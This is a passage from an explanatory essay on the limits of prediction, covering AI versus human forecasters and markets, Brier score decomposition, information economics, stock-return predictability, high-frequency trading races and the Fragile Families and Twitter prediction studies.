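These results largely answer the objection about old human scores and people working alone, at least for questions that resolve within a few months. They give the objection about question mix a little support. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions (a score of 3.47) but worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). The team answered only 99 questions, nine of them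 multiple-choice, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about 50 questions on subjects such as elections and wars. People took the first two places in the spring of 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest by late August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

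### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. An entrant could therefore score fairly well by repeating that price. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

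The correction matters because a few entries would look better than the market by luck. Dominus estimates that about 90 of the 527 entries could plausibly have been exactly as good as the market, and chance alone would make about two of those look better. The two that did were Cassi AI's system, which beat the market's Brier score by 0.022, and the median superforecaster, who beat it by 0.017.

Dominus argues that it is still fair to look at Cassi AI and the superforecasters without the correction, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. Their p-values are then 0.004 and 0.017 respectively, so both probably did add something. The test was also harder than it sounds because it used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price that entrants were shown (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084).

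The superforecasters also saw the older price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning. A high ForecastBench score is therefore not proof of independent judgment in either people or AI systems. The finding doesn't show that the people were better.

For weaker models, though, nearly all the accuracy on market questions comes from the market price. ForecastBench runs its own basic models both with and without the price. Converted to Brier scores, Dominus's figures for market questions are about 0.235 without it and 0.102 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 0.085.

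The Financial Times compared an AI forecaster with the market on US interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently done better than the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a rate cut when the market gave it a probability in the low 90s. Moving a forecast from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score for that question by only 0.0064.

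The AIA Forecaster is better evidence that an AI system can do more than copy market prices. In the live test, Alur and colleagues kept those prices out of its instructions and blocked the main prediction-market websites. The system still scored 0.100 on the 64 questions that closed, compared with 0.111 for the market, though the difference was not significant.

A harder test used 322 questions on politics, economics and technology from heavily traded prediction markets, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 compared with 0.126 for the AIA Forecaster. But a weighted average, with about two thirds of the weight on the market and one third on the AI, scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the AI's forecasts contained information missing from the market price.

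### What level scores say about the limit

If people were already near the limit of accuracy, AI systems would catch up with them and then stop improving. Two seasons of near-equal scores on FutureEval look a little like this, but they can't show how close either people or AI systems are to the limit, because the Brier score combines several things.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published an exact way to separate them in 1973. Group a forecaster's answers by the probability given. Let wₖ be the share of answers that gave probability pₖ, let oₖ be the share of those events that happened, and let o be the share of all events that happened. Then

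Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is calibration error, which is zero if events happen as often as the forecaster says. The second is resolution, which is large if the forecaster can separate events that are likely to happen from those that aren't. The third is the uncertainty of the events, which depends only on how often they happen, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

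Suppose half of all events happen, so the uncertainty is 0.25. Two forecasters each divide the events into a likely half and an unlikely half.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities given | 80% and 20% | 67% and 33% |
| How often the events happen | 80% and 20% | 85% and 15% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.03 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The scores are equal, but B knows more and is too cautious. If B said 85% and 15% instead, B's score would fall to 0.13 without any new information. The AIA Forecaster corrects for caution in this way, and the same method improves human forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that the superforecasters' median forecasts scored best with their log odds multiplied by 1.72, almost the same factor as for the AI.

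A perfectly calibrated forecaster may not have reached the limit of accuracy. Forecaster A is right about how often the events happen, but each event in the likely half might really have an 80% chance, in which case nobody could score better than 0.16. Or four fifths of those events might be certain to happen and the rest certain not to, with the difference visible in documents that A never read, in which case a perfect score would be possible. A's record would look the same in both cases. The uncertainty term can't be used to distinguish them, because it is the score of someone who knows only how often events happen in general, not the irreducible error.

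Disagreement between forecasters is more informative. For two forecasters with Brier scores B₁ and B₂, the average of their forecasts scores

(B₁ + B₂)/2 − (average squared gap between their forecasts)/4

If two forecasters both score 0.110 and their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, averaging their forecasts gives a better score, 0.1075. Nothing can improve on a forecaster who is already at the limit, so two forecasters who are truly equal in accuracy can both be at the limit only if they give the same forecast on every question.

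On 1,750 questions that were still open, the AIA Forecaster's forecasts typically differed from the market's by about 23 percentage points. A mixture of the two beat the market on the harder test, so the market price was not at the limit of what could be predicted from public information. The improvement was less than 5%, which is evidence that one of the best human benchmarks can be improved on, but not that it can be improved on by much.

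AI systems may also have caught up with people partly because they use human forecasts. Cassi AI's system, for example, compares its answer to a market question with the market price and re-evaluates its answer if the two are far apart. This step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01. A system that relies on human forecasts will tend to be about as accurate as people are, whether or not people are near the limit of achievable accuracy.

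Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no AI system has clearly outperformed the best human teams. The two main comparisons only partly test geopolitical forecasting, because many of their questions are about sports, business and economic data. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction has less support. A long plateau at the human level would strengthen it but would be slow to detect. The spring FutureEval had a margin of error of 3.6 points with 99 questions, and reducing that to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

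### Conditional and causal questions

Both comparisons measure how well forecasters predict what will happen, but someone making a decision usually needs to know what would happen under each option. The oil company in the earlier example needed to know the payoffs from drilling and from leaving the site alone. A forecast of whether it would drill would not have helped it decide.

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the questions. Several companies now offer conditional forecasts as a product. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought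 that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 30% if it is strong. A recession follows 60% of the time if the economy is weak and 10% if it is strong, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecasts are a 46% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 21% if it loses. A voter might conclude that the opposition causes recessions, even though the election result has no effect on the economy in this example.

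The remedy is to compare cases in which the economy was in the same state beforehand. With a weak economy, the chance of recession is 60% whoever wins. A real question would need many more conditions, and ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations. People could hardly forecast every combination, but an AI system could, at some extra cost. Alexander knows of at least one company that is trying something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

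Testing these forecasts is difficult because researchers can't rerun history with a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect. This would show whether a system can tell causes from coincidences in the game, but it would be weaker evidence about real economies, where the rules are unknown.

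### Forecasts of AI progress

Progress in AI has been unusually hard to forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies generally overestimated it, by a small amount.

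Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In a March 2025 article, Todd estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Many people accused the article of accepting the hype of AI company leaders, but progress was faster than it estimated.

Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year.

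The speed at which AI caught up with superforecasters was also a surprise. Good Judgment reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI matched that score within five months, though it has not yet clearly beaten it.

Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think these misses reveal a fault in the forecasters. Many of the forecasts depended on the overall speed of AI development, so one surprise could make dozens of them wrong at once, and those errors should count as only a few misses.

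But these errors are hard to explain by randomness alone, because some people did better at the time. Todd found that someone would have been fairly accurate if they had predicted that whatever company leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. This suggests useful information was available and most forecasters gave it too little weight. The evidence is not conclusive, because company leaders have reasons to be optimistic in any period and would look like good forecasters whenever progress happened to be fast.

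## How much profit new information leaves in financial markets

A forecaster with better probabilities than the market can make money by trading against it, but each trade moves the price toward the forecast. Kelly's gambler didn't have this problem because his bets didn't change the odds.

Suppose a share trades at $100, and a trader works out from a satellite picture of a factory that the share is worth $101. Other investors offer to sell 1,000 shares at $100.01, another 1,000 at $100.02, and so on. The trader makes 99 cents on each of the first 1,000 shares, 98 cents on each of the next 1,000, and nothing on those at $101. Buying all the shares offered up to that price costs about $10 million and makes a profit of $49,500.

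Even a trader with $10 billion could make no more than this from the same picture, and a trader who saw it a minute later would make nothing. If the share were worth $102, the gain would be about four times as large, because the trader could buy twice as many shares at twice the average profit per share. In practice the gain is often smaller, because sellers raise their prices when they notice someone buying.

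### Why prices cannot reflect everything

If prices always reflected all available information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. But then there would be no research for prices to reflect. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled the equilibrium between these two effects in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980).

Traders in the model can buy a risky asset whose payoff is θ + ε. Anyone can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price. When θ is high, the informed traders buy and push the price up, so the others can infer that θ is probably high. They can't be certain, because the price also rises when supply happens to be low.

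As more traders pay for research, each gains less from it. The price reveals more of what they know, and they have fewer uninformed people to trade with. Traders keep buying research until those who pay are no better off than those who don't, which happens when

Var(payoff | price) / Var(payoff | θ) = e^(2ac)

Here Var is the variance, a measure of uncertainty, and a is the traders' aversion to risk. Every random quantity in the model follows a bell curve, so half the base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits that θ adds to what the price already reveals. That number is ac / ln 2, or about 1.44ac, so the information missing from the price is proportional to the cost of finding it.

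Suppose 1/a is $1 million, which means roughly that a trader would barely be willing to accept an even chance of winning $1 million or losing $500,000. Suppose also that θ accounts for half of the variation in the payoff, so that knowing θ gives someone who can't see the price 0.5 bits of information about the payoff.

| Cost of the research | Bits missing from the price | Share of the variation in θ that the price reveals |
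|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.29 | 51% |
| $100,000 | 0.14 | 78% |
| $50,000 | 0.07 | 89% |
| $10,000 | 0.014 | 98% |

If the research costs more than about $347,000, nobody buys it. The table applies when some traders buy the research and others don't, and its values don't depend on how much the supply varies. More random variation in supply hides informed trading better, but this leads more traders to buy the research, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

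Without random variation, the market has no equilibrium. If anyone pays for the research, everyone can infer θ from the price, so the person who paid would do better to stop. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and paying becomes worthwhile again. Markets where almost everyone is informed also have very little trading, because people with nearly the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

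Cheaper research therefore helps a single trader much more than it helps traders as a group. If the cost falls from $50,000 to $10,000 for everyone, prices become more accurate, but informed traders still end up no better off than uninformed ones. If it falls for only one small trader, prices still reflect the other traders' costs, and that trader keeps the $40,000 difference. A trader with a lot of capital would keep less of the advantage per dollar, because large trades move the price.

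### Private gain and social gain

A trader's profit measures what information is worth to that trader, which can be very different from its value to society. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguishes foreknowledge, such as knowing next season's weather, from discovery, such as finding out the properties of a material. Everyone will eventually learn what the weather is, so the only advantage of foreknowledge is having it early.

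Hirshleifer gives an example in which everyone has 100 units of corn today. Next season has a 60% chance of being good. Each person will receive another 200 units if it is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on future corn. A claim to one unit that pays only in a good season trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and one that pays only in a bad season trades for 0.5.

Suppose one person secretly learns that next season will be good. They can sell their 80 bad-season claims, which they know are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn and use that to buy 133 more good-season claims. They will then have 333 units of corn next season instead of 200. But if everyone hears the news at once, nobody will buy the bad-season claims. The price of a good-season claim rises to 0.5 units of today's corn, and everyone still has 200 units next season. The community should pay nothing for the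 news because it doesn't produce any more corn.

The news is more useful if people can still change what they plant. Suppose each person can give up one unit of today's corn to grow an extra 2.5 units in a good season or an extra 2.5 in a bad one, but not both. At the original prices the bad-season crop is worth 1.25 and the good-season crop 0.75, so everyone plants for a bad season. Public news that the season will be good would make them all switch, and they would grow more corn as a result.

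The person with secret knowledge still plants for a bad season, because claims on that crop sell for more. They make a large profit without improving any decision about what to grow. However, once they have bought good-season claims, they have a reason to publish the news, because publishing it raises the value of those claims. Other people can then plant the right crop.

### How little of stock returns is predictable

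Researchers often measure predictability by out-of-sample R², the share of the variation in new cases that a model predicts. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than a simple benchmark such as guessing the average. In 2020, Gu, Kelly and Xiu compared many machine-learning methods on US stocks, and their best neural networks reached about 0.4% for monthly returns. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) reports that out-of-sample R² for stock returns generally stays below 1%.

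Daily returns are even harder to predict. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (October 2026) compared eight forecasting models, including small neural networks whose structure evolves during training. The evolved networks had the highest average correlation with the next day's returns, at 0.0106. Squaring this gives an R² of about 0.01%.

The evolved networks nevertheless returned an average of 11.0% a year after costs over three years of simulated trading, compared with 2.6% for buying and holding the stocks. Only three of the eight models beat buying and holding, and two older kinds of network lost about 5% a year. PatchTST, a transformer, had the second-highest correlation, but the transformers' losses on some groups of stocks offset their gains on others, so their average yearly returns were near or below zero. With correlations this small, a model's rank over three years of trading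 could depend a lot on luck.

Returns may be more predictable in principle than a low R² suggests. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that a model trained on limited data can't fully recover the true pattern, so tests on new data understate how predictable returns are. Suppose 14 indicators together could predict 1% of the variation in monthly returns, and a researcher estimates their effects by ordinary regression on 1,000 months of data, or about 83 years. Errors in the estimates would lower the R² on new data by about 14/1,000, or 1.4 percentage points, to around −0.4%. The pattern is real, but without more data the model would predict returns less accurately than guessing the average.

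Machine learning has probably improved these forecasts, but *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how large the gains are and how hard they are to exploit.

### How a tiny edge can pay

Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, said its forecasts were right 50.75% of the time and that this was enough to make billions, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). If every bet wins or loses the same amount, this accuracy corresponds to an R² of 0.015², or about 0.02%.

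If 50.75% of bets win and each bet gains or loses $1,000, the average gain per bet is 0.5075 × $1,000 − 0.4925 × $1,000 = $15. The expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but if the bets are independent, the typical size of the random swings in that total grows only with the square root of the number of bets.

| Number of independent bets | Average total gain | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss |
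|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,500 | $10,000 | 40% |
| 1,000 | $15,000 | $32,000 | 31% |
| 10,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | 7% |
| 100,000 | $1.5 million | $316,000 | about 1 in a million |

In Kelly's terms, each bet provides only 0.00016 bits, so someone betting one at a time would need about 6,000 bets to double their money, but a firm can make thousands at once.

But bets on stocks are rarely independent, because many depend on the same news about interest rates or oil. Gu, Kelly and Xiu tested a portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecast returns and bet against the tenth with the lowest. Before trading costs, its average yearly return was 1.35 times its standard deviation. The portfolio held hundreds of stocks, but about 38 independent bets a month with an R² of 0.4% would have done as well.

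Trading costs can also eliminate such a small edge. If the stock typically moves by 1%, a trader has to hold $100,000 of it to win or lose $1,000, so the $15 edge is 0.015% of the position. Aquilina and colleagues put the average effective spread, a measure of what traders pay to buy and sell immediately, at just over 0.03% in their London data. A trader who paid that would lose money on average despite being right more often than wrong.

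### Investor flows in Korea

South Korea's stock exchange publishes how much of each stock foreign investors, institutions and individuals buy and sell each day. In *Information Propagation Across Investor Types*, Kang (2026) measured how many bits of information these records provide about the next day's returns, using data on 100 of the largest Korean stocks over 1,231 trading days.

All six signals that Kang built from the records contained 0.0000 bits of information about the average return of the market as a whole. By Kelly's theorem, a gambler with these signals could earn no more than the risk-free interest rate. Kang also calculates that no method could use them to predict the market's direction correctly more than 52.2% of the time. But the entropy Kang reports implies that the market moved in its more common direction on 52.2% of days, so guessing that direction every day would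 be equally accurate.

The result is good evidence that the flows contain no large, easily usable signal about the whole market, but it can't rule out a smaller one that is still profitable. An edge like Mercer's would provide only 0.00016 bits of information per day. In 1,231 days of yes-or-no data, two unrelated series would appear by chance to share about 0.0006 bits on average, so an edge that small would be too small to detect in this data.

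The flows may reveal more about individual stocks. Kang's estimates for individual stocks average 0.005 to 0.008 bits a day, and three of the six signals significantly predicted which stocks would do better the next day. Even 0.005 bits a day could in theory add 1.25 doublings of wealth a year, which is implausibly high, so much of this is probably estimation error. But the paper also lists returns of 14% to 23% a year for the signals from foreign investors and institutions, so the true value is unlikely to be exactly zero.

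Kang also found that the three groups' trades mostly provide the same information about a stock, so combining them adds little. This suggests the groups are reacting to the same public news. The data are daily, so they can't show whether one group reacts a few minutes before another.

### Races that last microseconds

Some news is so easy to interpret that traders compete almost entirely on speed. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 index jumps in Chicago, offers to trade related securities around the world are briefly out of date. Trading firms race to accept those offers before the people who made them can cancel.

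Ordinary exchange records leave out failed orders, so they show who won a race but not who lost, or even that there was a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all 2.2 billion messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. These included notices telling firms that they had been too late.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The maximum gap was usually about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500. In a typical stock from the 100 largest companies, the researchers found 537 races per day, or about one per minute. If messages arrived at random, fewer than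 four pairs a day would fall within 500 microseconds of each other.

The gap between the winner and the first loser was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and an average of 79. Light travels 1.5 kilometers in 5 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

For an average stock in the top 100, races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of them had lost money one second later. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year, or $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race.

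This money comes from the people whose offers are out of date. To cover the losses, anyone who offers to trade has to charge other investors a wider margin. The cost is about £5 for every £100,000 traded outside races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors. Six firms won 82% of the races, while other firms had made 58% of the offers that the winners accepted.

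A firm earns as much by beating its rivals by 5 microseconds as by 500, because the exchange processes messages one at a time and the first order can take all the shares on offer. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that being first would be profitable even if every firm received the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, because the exchange would still process one order first. They proposed frequent auctions instead, in which orders that arrive within the same short interval compete on price.

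These races are close to Hirshleifer's case of foreknowledge with no social value, because a price that becomes accurate a few microseconds sooner is very unlikely to change what any company produces. By these estimates, an agent that won every such race in the world's stock markets would make only about $5 billion a year, and better forecasts of the economy would hardly help it win.

### What greater computing power could find

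A more capable trader could also look for patterns that rivals lack the computing power to learn, even in data everyone has. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) applies Finzi and colleagues' measure of learnable structure to this problem.

The paper derives a limit on the extra growth an investor with limited computing power can achieve. The limit depends on how many bits the investor's model saves in predicting returns, minus the bits needed to describe the model. Suppose a pattern takes 500 bits to describe and improves forecasts by a total of 0.05 bits per trading day. The savings would take 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, to match the length of the description, and the pattern might disappear long before then. If a pattern applied to many stocks at once, the savings could reach that point much sooner.

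The same approach explains why such an advantage shrinks. As rivals get more computing power, they learn the pattern too, and their trades build it into the price. The investor's own trades also reveal information about the pattern. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't estimate how many such patterns remain in real markets.

### AI traders in 2025 and 2026

Public tests of AI traders have been short. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1 in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two and a half weeks, the best model was up 22%, another was up 5%, and the other four were down between 31% and 63%. The ranking is weak evidence of skill because the swings were so large and the contest so short, and those models are now well out of date.

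Some founders of AI forecasting companies report much better results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes two such reports and believes both. A founder from Preseen said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A founder from FutureSearch reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

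The Kalshi result would not require extraordinary accuracy. Turning $35 into $2 million takes 15.8 doublings. A gambler who used Kelly's rule could expect that many from 1,000 successive even-money bets if about 57% of their tips were right. Alexander notes that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week, while a person might need several hours to research each one.

Luck could also produce such a result, but in fair bets the chance of ever multiplying a stake by 57,000 is at most one in 57,000, whatever the strategy. If a million people tried it with $35 each, up to about 17 would succeed on average, and only their stories would spread. There are far fewer than a million AI forecasting companies, so if the founder's account is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation. Preseen's bot also beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus forecasting contest about finance, but another Preseen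 entry had fallen to about 40th place in the summer Metaculus Cup when Alexander wrote.

Luck is a much better explanation for a result like FutureSearch's. Suppose an unskilled fund's yearly return differs from the market's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About one such fund in nine would beat the market by 25 points in a given year, and the chance that at least one of ten would do so is about two in three. Even a fund with a real advantage of 10 points a year would need about 16 years for its average lead to reach twice the standard error. Founders with poor returns are also less likely to talk about them at a conference.

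Large gains on small stakes are also hard to scale up. Traders on prediction markets can often bet only a few thousand dollars before their own bets correct the price. If Preseen's AI repeated its performance for another seven months, its $2 million would become more than $100 billion. When Alexander asked whether it could do this, the founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

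## Why large datasets predict little about lives and viral posts

Traders weaken patterns in prices by betting on them. Hardly anyone can bet on a child's school grades, so betting doesn't weaken the patterns in people's lives, and a researcher with enough data might expect to find strong ones.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well life outcomes can be predicted by running a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. (One of the colleagues was Narayanan, who expects people to be close to the limit of how well world events can be forecast.) The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents when each child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and later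 questioned teachers and the children. They also tested the children's vocabulary and took notes on their homes and neighborhoods.

The contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, all from the first nine years of the child's life. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship (problems such as hunger and unpaid bills), whether the household had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. This was easier than real forecasting, because someone predicting a nine-year-old's future doesn't yet have age-15 outcomes for other children of the same generation.

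The organizers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The table shows the best out-of-sample R² and how much smaller the typical error was than the error from guessing the average for everyone.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| School grades | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit, eviction, layoff and job training | 0.03 to 0.06 | 2% to 3% |

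Grades ran from 1 to 4. Guessing the average for every child gave a typical error of 0.65 points, and the best model reduced this to 0.59. If grades and predictions followed bell curves, the winning team would have extracted about 0.15 bits of information on each child's grades from the 12,942 variables.

The organizers also ran an ordinary regression with only four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression, and many were less accurate.

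Some models matched the training data almost perfectly but scored close to zero on new families. Only 1,165 children in the training data had a usable grade average, so there were 11 times as many variables as children, and a flexible model could easily find combinations of variables that matched the grades by coincidence.

The teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, so averaging them hardly helped. Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended mostly on which family a team was predicting and very little on the team's method. But predictions this weak produce that pattern almost automatically, because any model that stays close to the average will make its large errors on the same families. For example, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that eviction affected about 6% of families in the training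 data. A model that gives every family a 6% chance of eviction has a squared error of 0.004 for families that keep their homes and 0.88 for those that don't.

A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose a well-calibrated model for eviction has an R² of 0.05 and divides families into a high-risk tenth and everyone else. About 22% of the high-risk group would be evicted, compared with 4% of the rest. A charity that could help only one family in ten would reach about 37% of those facing eviction if it chose the high-risk group, compared with 10% if it chose at random.

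Sara McLanahan, one of the organizers, said that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* (Garip, 2020) adds that the dataset may have been too small for machine learning to show its strengths.

### Interviews with forty families

To choose between these explanations, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They focused on grades and deliberately included many children who had done much better or worse than the most accurate model predicted. The main interviewer did not know the children's predicted or actual grades.

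They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y|X))²]

Here X is everything on record about a child up to age 9, Y is the child's grade average at 15, and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first part, irreducible error, is how much grades vary among children with identical records. The second, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the average grade of those children.

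Suppose half of the children with a certain record average 2.5 and the other half 3.5, while the model predicts 2.8 for all of them. The best possible prediction is 3.0, which would still have a squared error of 0.25. The model's squared error is 0.29, and a better model could remove only the 0.04 that comes from learning error.

The interviews revealed three sources of irreducible error, one of which was events after age 9. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood with two employed parents, but her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term whose grades the model was predicting, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered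 after his mother stopped him from working downstairs.

Prediction errors also came from facts that the study could have recorded but didn't. When Lola was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school every morning and her grandparents helped her get into a better school. Her grade point average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

The third was crude measurement. At age 9, Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close," the most negative answer available. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but the model could not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant. It predicted an average of 2.71, and hers was 1.25.

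These stories are plausible, but they are weak evidence about causes. A long interview would probably turn up a death, a helpful neighbor or a bad school term in many lives, including those of children whose grades matched the prediction. The interviews also can't show how much of the total error was irreducible.

In principle, researchers could estimate that share from the data. Any model must give two people with identical records the same prediction, so any difference between their outcomes reveals error that no model could avoid. *As good as it gets?* extends this idea to people whose records are very similar. But the Challenge data had nearly 13,000 variables, so probably no two children were similar enough for this to work well.

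Whether more data would help depends on what kind of data it is.

| What researchers add | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More families | stays the same | falls |
| More variables | falls | may rise |
| Both | falls | may rise or fall |

Adding variables can increase learning error because each one multiplies the number of possible records. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert narrowed the list to 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, the model would still require estimating 500,500 numbers from data on at most 2,121 children.

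The interviews also did not produce a short list of questions that the study should have asked, because what mattered differed from child to child. A wealthy family from another state mentored one boy, and a landlord built a basement gym for another. For these reasons, Lundberg and colleagues expect most long-range predictions from survey data to be poor.

A constant stream of data would help forecasts account for events after age 9. An agent that followed Bella's family from month to month would learn of her father's death when it happened and could lower its forecast for her next report card. Lundberg and colleagues accept that predictions over very short periods, such as a day, may be an exception. But data collected later wouldn't help a social worker who has to decide at age 9 which children to support.

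### How far a post will spread

Social media posts are a useful comparison because researchers have data on far more posts than childhoods. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many retweets a post containing a link would get, using only information available before it was posted. They had data on 852 million posts that 51 million Twitter users made in February 2015.

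| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| The post's content, including how well the same link had done before | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| The same, plus the success of the user's earlier posts | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million posts with complete information | 0.48 |

The best earlier result was about 0.34. Most of the accuracy came from one variable, the average number of retweets the user's last 200 posts received. Adding details about the content and how well it matched the user's usual subjects made almost no difference.

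Martin and colleagues conclude that much of the unexplained variation is probably luck. The result alone is weak evidence for this, because their variables might all have missed an important fact, such as what else was in the news that day. They therefore built a simulation of Twitter in which they had complete information.

The simulated network had seven million users. Whenever someone shared a post, each of their followers had the same fixed chance of sharing it. The researchers defined a post's quality as the average number of new people who shared it for each person who already had. They released each post 1,000 times from the same user, so differences between those runs were due only to luck. In all, they simulated eight billion releases.

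When all posts had the same quality, a forecaster who knew everything except luck could reach an R² of 0.93 at realistic settings. When quality varied by just 15% from post to post, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the exact quality of each one. Errors in estimating quality also reduced accuracy quickly. In one setting, R² fell from 0.8 to less than 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20% to 30%.

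A forecaster does worse when posts differ in ways the forecaster can see, because better posts are also less predictable. In the simplest model, if each sharer brings in r new sharers on average, the expected total number of sharers is 1/(1 − r) and the variance is r/(1 − r)³.

| New sharers per sharer | Average total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
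| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |

A few posts near the bottom of the table can account for most of the variation in the dataset, and knowing their quality does little to predict how far any one of them will spread.

If Twitter resembled the simulation with a limit of 0.60, luck would account for 40 of the 52 percentage points of variation that the best real model left unexplained, and missing information for the other 12. But the 15% figure is only an illustration, and the simulation leaves out the close-knit groups and limited attention spans found in real networks. So luck could account for most of the unexplained variation, but the simulations can't show that it does.

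### The same songs in eight worlds

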